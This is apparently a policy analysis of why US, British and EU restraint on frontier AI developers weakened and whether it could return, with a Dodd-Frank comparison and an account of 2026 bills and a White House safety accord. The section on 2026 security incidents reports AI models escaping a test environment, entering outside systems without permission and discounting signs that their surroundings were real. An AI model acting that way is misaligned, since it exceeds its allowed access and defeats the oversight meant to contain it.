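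Fear of falling behind was present in all three cases where restraint weakened, which were Washington, London and the EU's retreat on high-risk uses. Lobbying was too, though Britain publishes too little about it to show how much took place. Election money isn't necessary for restraint to weaken, because Britain abandoned its bill without it, and neither is heavy dependence on AI investment. Legislative gridlock can't explain the British outcome, because Labour had a large majority.

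Fear of falling behind is not enough by itself to weaken restraint. This fear was strong in the EU, which still kept its rules for frontier models. Its large market and the law it had already passed are plausible reasons why. China, which trails the United States, also regulates its developers.

British ministers say, in effect, that they would accept rules if other countries did too. This resembles the assurance game, in which each side holds back only if it trusts the other to do the same. It also means that American decisions can weaken restraint in other countries without American lobbying there, because no smaller country wants to regulate first.

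Three cases can't prove which factor mattered. The five factors in the table, each either present or absent, allow 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most three. The cases also aren't independent, since the same American companies operate in all of them and Britain was reacting to Washington. A better test would need a country that has its own frontier developers and doesn't fear foreign competition, but no such country exists.

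## Can restraint return? What each explanation predicts and what 2026 showed

If something has kept governments from restraining AI developers, restraint should return once that cause weakens. Several of the supposed causes changed in 2026. AI models broke into real companies' systems, donors who want regulation outspent the industry in at least one prominent race, and voters elected a new majority in Congress. By early December, the federal government's main public response was a set of promises from six companies, with dates attached.

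### What would have to change

A legislator who fears an industry super PAC has to weigh the votes they would lose to its advertisements against the votes they would gain by supporting a popular rule. Suppose 3% of voters would choose between candidates on AI regulation alone, and they favour more of it by 66% to 12%, the split in the Navigator survey. Supporting a rule then gains 0.03 × 54, or about 1.6 percentage points. If the legislator would lose 2 points to hostile advertising, they do better by staying quiet. Supporting the rule becomes the better choice if the share of voters who care rises to 5%, which lifts the gain to 2.7 points, or if a rival super PAC wins back one of the lost points. Apart from the survey split, these numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the organised-money explanation predicts that restraint will return when more voters care about the issue or when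 rival money offsets the industry's spending.

If economic dependence explains weak restraint, officials hold back because they fear losing investment. The loss they fear from a rule is roughly total AI investment multiplied by the share the rule would deter, so they should become more willing to regulate when either number falls. Rules that deter little investment, such as audits, should therefore return well before licensing or a halt to training.

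Under the rivalry explanation, restraint can return in two ways. A government that fears losing a decisive lead over China can accept some delay if it feels the lead is safe. It can also accept limits if it can check that China is observing the same ones.

If the rival view is right, officials who doubted the danger should act once they see harm. But officials who object to regulation on principle won't, so restraint has to wait until voters replace them. In a divided government, voters would have to replace the president too.

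A law passed soon after a disaster, like the 1938 drug law, would fit both the money explanation and the rival view. The years after the disaster are more informative, because voters' attention fades while the evidence remains. If the rules weaken during those years, industry influence was probably part of what had held regulation back before the disaster. American bank regulation after 2008 is a good test.

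### Finance from the 2008 crisis to the 2018 rollback

In 1998 Brooksley Born, who ran the agency that oversees futures markets, asked whether the government should regulate derivatives that banks traded privately. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a bundle of mortgages. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities regulator opposed her inquiry, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

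The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, after heavy losses on mortgages. The American economy lost nearly nine million jobs in the recession. In October 2008 Alan Greenspan, who had led the Federal Reserve until 2006, told Congress that he had been wrong to presume that banks' self-interest would protect their shareholders. The rival view predicts that a sincere official who sees harm will change his mind, as Greenspan did.

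President Barack Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's failure. The act made large banks plan for their own orderly failure and pass annual stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession. It also sent many derivatives through central clearing houses, restricted banks' trading for their own profit and created a consumer protection agency. The finance, insurance and property industries could not stop the act, despite spending more than $400 million a year on federal lobbying. In April 2010 the securities regulator sued Goldman Sachs for misleading investors about a mortgage product, and the Senate passed its version of the bill less than five weeks later.

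Opponents could still weaken the bill. Democrats needed a few Republicans to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and one of them, Scott Brown of Massachusetts, objected to a levy of about $19 billion on large financial companies. Negotiators removed the levy, and the Senate passed the bill 60 to 39.

The act then left agencies to write about 400 rules, and three years later they had finished about two-fifths of them. In 2013 The New York Times found that recommendations from Citigroup appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to loosen a rule on derivatives. Congress passed a version of that change in December 2014 as part of a spending bill that kept the government open. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts this kind of help with drafting, and the subject was obscure enough to fit Culpepper's account of quiet politics.

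Congress made a larger rollback in May 2018, raising the threshold at which the act's stricter supervision applied automatically to banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. The Senate passed the change 67 to 31, with 17 of the yes votes from the Democratic side. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015, failed in March 2023 with about $209 billion in assets. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that weaker standards after 2018 had impeded supervision.

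Some supporters of the rollback sincerely thought the original threshold was too low, including Barney Frank, the Democrat for whom the Dodd-Frank Act is partly named. He said he reached that view before he joined the board of Signature Bank in 2015. Signature failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank.

Much of Dodd-Frank survived. The House voted in 2017 to repeal far more of it, but the Senate never took up that bill. Once the law was in place, blocking power protected it, as it later protected the European Union's rules on frontier models. The case suggests that visible harm can overcome a rich lobby for a year or two, and that laws Congress passes in that time are fairly hard to repeal. The lobby has more success afterwards in influencing technical rules and thresholds.

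### Where the likeness to AI fails

Supporters of Dodd-Frank could point to millions of people who had lost a job or a home. Nobody could point to similar harm from the AI incidents of 2026. Democrats also held the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2010, while in 2027 any AI bill will need the signature of a president who has called warnings about AI a hoax.

Banks were easier to supervise than AI developers are. Federal agencies already employed thousands of bank examiners, whereas few federal officials can test a frontier model. Bankers warned that strict rules would help foreign competitors, much as opponents of AI rules warn about China. But in 2010 regulators from 27 jurisdictions, including China, agreed on minimum levels of bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Governments can check a bank's capital in its audited accounts much more easily than they could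 detect a secret training run.

Banks mostly opposed the new rules together, whereas one of the leading AI developers funds a campaign for regulation, and this difference favours restraint.

Congress was also able to repair bank regulation after the disaster, which would be impossible if the first AI disaster were irreversible.

### The security incidents of 2026

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Mascellino recounts that Anthropic then reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered outside systems without permission, and that Meta disclosed its own incident. According to Anthropic's assessment, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

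Within days of the OpenAI incident, on 23 July, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models, and let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). State bills that followed California's vetoed S.B. 1047 had left out its shutdown requirement, but the federal bill revived the idea with a Republican sponsor.

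On the same day, Lori Trahan, Jay Obernolte and four other House members from both parties introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, said in a release from Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The incident probably affected when the bill was introduced more than whether it was introduced, since the sponsors had published a draft in June.

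Alarm about AI led to talks in the Senate but no vote. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. On 15 September, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, which would have the Energy Department test advanced models. House members made a similar appeal the next day, in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). By 29 September the Senate talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

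Most Republican leaders did not treat AI regulation as urgent. Roll Call reported that Republican senators had not discussed it in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would get "any traction". Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could "self-police". The day before, President Trump had posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

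Visible harm therefore had some of the effect the rival view predicts. It brought strict proposals back and gave them Republican sponsors. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected the word "hoax", although he still wanted industry to write the first rules. But the incidents did not persuade the people who could schedule a vote or veto the result. Most voters also found the harm hard to picture. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, but only 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

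### The accord of 29 September

The White House responded to the incidents with an agreement instead of a bill. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which a White House statement in December listed as SpaceX.

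The accord describes four layers of control but sets no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What the companies promised | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
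| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers and receive their reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord asks for more than most American law, since none of the three state laws requires an outside audit before 2028. But it has no legal force, and Trump called it only "morally binding". The companies only "will aim to" hold the board meetings on time, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies are also to write their own minimum standards, so an auditor could find full compliance with weak ones.

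Every explanation can account for this result. The accord placed little burden on the industry, whose leaders had given generously to support the president. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. The accord did not threaten investment, and Trump repeated his support for rapid data-centre construction on the day he signed it. It also did not slow anyone in a race with China, and it suited a president who believes that companies should police themselves.

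Supporters of regulation disagree about whether such an accord helps them. It could make a law easier to pass, because companies that already pay for audits have less reason to oppose a law requiring them. Companies' voluntary safety policies became the model for the state laws in much the same way, and the accord's text includes a statement that codifying the measures may eventually make sense. Amodei called the accord "a start". But an accord also gives legislators a reason to wait. Basu reported that David Sacks treated the matter as settled and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". News that the Senate talks had stalled came out earlier on the day of the signing, so the signing did not cause the stall, but Trump and Johnson had been planning a meeting with AI leaders for two weeks.

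### The Trahan and Obernolte bill

The most developed federal proposal began as a compromise over state laws. On 4 June 2026 Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Obernolte, a California Republican, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, Roll Call reported. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

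Groups representing industry, labour and civil society all objected to the exchange, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson called the preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Carson leads Public First Action, the network that Anthropic funds, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Rival money therefore does not always help federal restraint, since it can be used to block a bill that trades state rules for federal ones. LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should reject the draft but would welcome a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

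The FRONTIER Act, which followed seven weeks later, moved in that direction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the June draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident instead of 15 days. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the other duties, which grow with a developer's size:

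- All developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also publish a safety plan, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit.
- Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending would also hire a government-licensed verifier to assess continuously whether they control catastrophic risk well enough.

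The bill defines "well enough" as reducing risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is a hard judgement to leave to a verifier that the developer pays. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage products they rated, and gave many of those products top ratings. To address this problem, the bill requires Congress's audit office to report every year on whether verifiers remain independent, which *Congress moves at tech pace* treats as a lesson from finance. The revenue tests leave another gap, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would escape both the audit and the verifier.

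The bill's strongest provision would allow an order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if the Commerce Secretary found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could challenge the order in court, and violating it would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. Violating a final order for all 90 days could therefore cost a company $900 million, which is 300 times the largest penalty in the New York and Illinois laws.

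This would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. Companies would gain something from the bill, because officials could no longer improvise as they did in June with the export-control order against Anthropic. A developer that fears sudden private demands might reasonably prefer a procedure with written reasons and a judge.

The bill would still displace state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports, including the California, New York and Illinois laws named in its summary. States would keep their general laws and their rules protecting children. Federal penalties would be higher than the state ones, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. But the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official in charge and decide whether to issue emergency orders. A secretary who opposed regulation could leave the stricter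 federal law mostly unenforced after it had replaced modest laws that states were enforcing.

The House has not voted on the bill. It went to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. If it has not passed both chambers when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### The Congress of 2027

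Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote in 2027, and AI has become part of their leadership contest. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland is challenging Chuck Schumer to lead the party in the Senate. On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both, asking for a "day-one plan" for AI regulation. In the letter, he calls for independent evaluation of models and suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves (Office of Sen. Hickenlooper, 2026). Gioino (2026) reports in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* that he also wants to keep racing China while regulating frontier models like nuclear weapons and aeroplanes, so a politician can evidently believe in the race and still support strict rules.

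Democrats have not settled who should write those rules. In September, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate select committee, a panel set up for a particular subject (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Hickenlooper took up the idea in November, when senators were debating how to establish guardrails quickly (Associated Press, 2026, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*). Van Hollen answered with a different plan to create a joint committee of both parties, give existing committees a larger oversight role, and pass bills that require independent evaluation and make developers liable for harm (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

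A new committee could build expertise and, in Hickenlooper's words, shine a "constant spotlight on AI". That attention could matter a lot if Culpepper is right, because the bank rules weakened after voters stopped watching. But many select committees can only investigate and recommend, while the existing committees can send bills to the floor. A new committee could also spend its first months arguing over its powers, and leaders who wanted to avoid a vote could refer the subject to it.

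From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena documents and testimony without Trump's signature. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list planned inquiries into AI companies, data centres and the industry's ties to the White House. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) connects the party's wider plans to the rogue cyberattacks. Investigations can keep the subject in the news and uncover evidence for a law, but they don't restrain a developer by themselves.

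Passing that law will be harder. According to Hickenlooper's letter, Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end debate. That seems possible for a moderate bill, since Hawley and other Republicans have sponsored safety measures. Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but overriding a veto would still take 67 senators, including at least 11 Republicans, and 290 of the 435 House members.

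Democrats have two ways to make a veto less likely. They could attach AI rules to a bill that Trump needs, such as the annual defence bill. Banks used a spending bill in the same way in 2014. They could also offer Trump the national standard he has asked for since 2025. The industry has failed to get the preemption of state laws it wants, so this time it needs Congress to pass something. Democrats could demand audits and emergency powers in exchange, roughly the bargain in the FRONTIER Act, but they would have to give up state laws that many of them want to keep. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

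### The predictions and the events that could test them

The evidence from 2026 counts most against the claim that a safe lead over China would permit restraint. Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" and used that as a reason not to slow down. He may still accept limits that both countries can verify, but neither government has proposed any.

Economic dependence did little better. Falling share prices did not bring binding rules, and even audits remained voluntary at the federal level.

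The money explanation and the rival view are harder to tell apart. Salience, rival money and evidence of danger all rose during 2026, while Republicans still controlled Congress and the presidency. In 2027 Democrats will control the agenda, which removes one obstacle but not the lobbying. If their leaders never hold a vote on audits, neither Republican conviction nor the veto will be a good explanation.

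| Explanation | Restraint should return when | Evidence by early December 2026 | Dated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised money | Voters care more about AI, or rival money balances the industry's | Both conditions improved; Illinois required audits, but Congress did not | 1 January 2028, when Illinois audits begin. For: lobbyists have quietly weakened or delayed them. Against: they begin unchanged |
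| Economic dependence | AI investment matters less, or a rule does not threaten it | Share prices fell without leading to binding rules; cheap federal audits stayed voluntary | 19 January 2027, when Gina Hinojosa takes office in Texas. For: she drops her promised data-centre pause to protect investment. Against: she imposes it |
| Rivalry with China | The lead feels safe, or both sides can verify limits | Trump called the lead large but still opposed rules; no system of verification exists | 3 January 2027, when unfinished bills lapse. For: Trump has signed a defence bill with strict chip controls. Against: he has had them removed |
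| Rival view: too little evidence | Officials see harm | The incidents led to bills and a voluntary accord, but no law | 31 January 2027, when the companies' minimum standards are due. For: companies miss the date and the White House seeks binding rules. Against: they miss it and the White House does nothing |
| Rival view: conviction and divided government | New people hold enough offices | Voters replaced the majority in Congress, but Trump keeps the veto until January 2029 | 31 December 2027. For: both chambers have passed an audit law and a veto has stopped it. Against: Democratic leaders have never held a vote |
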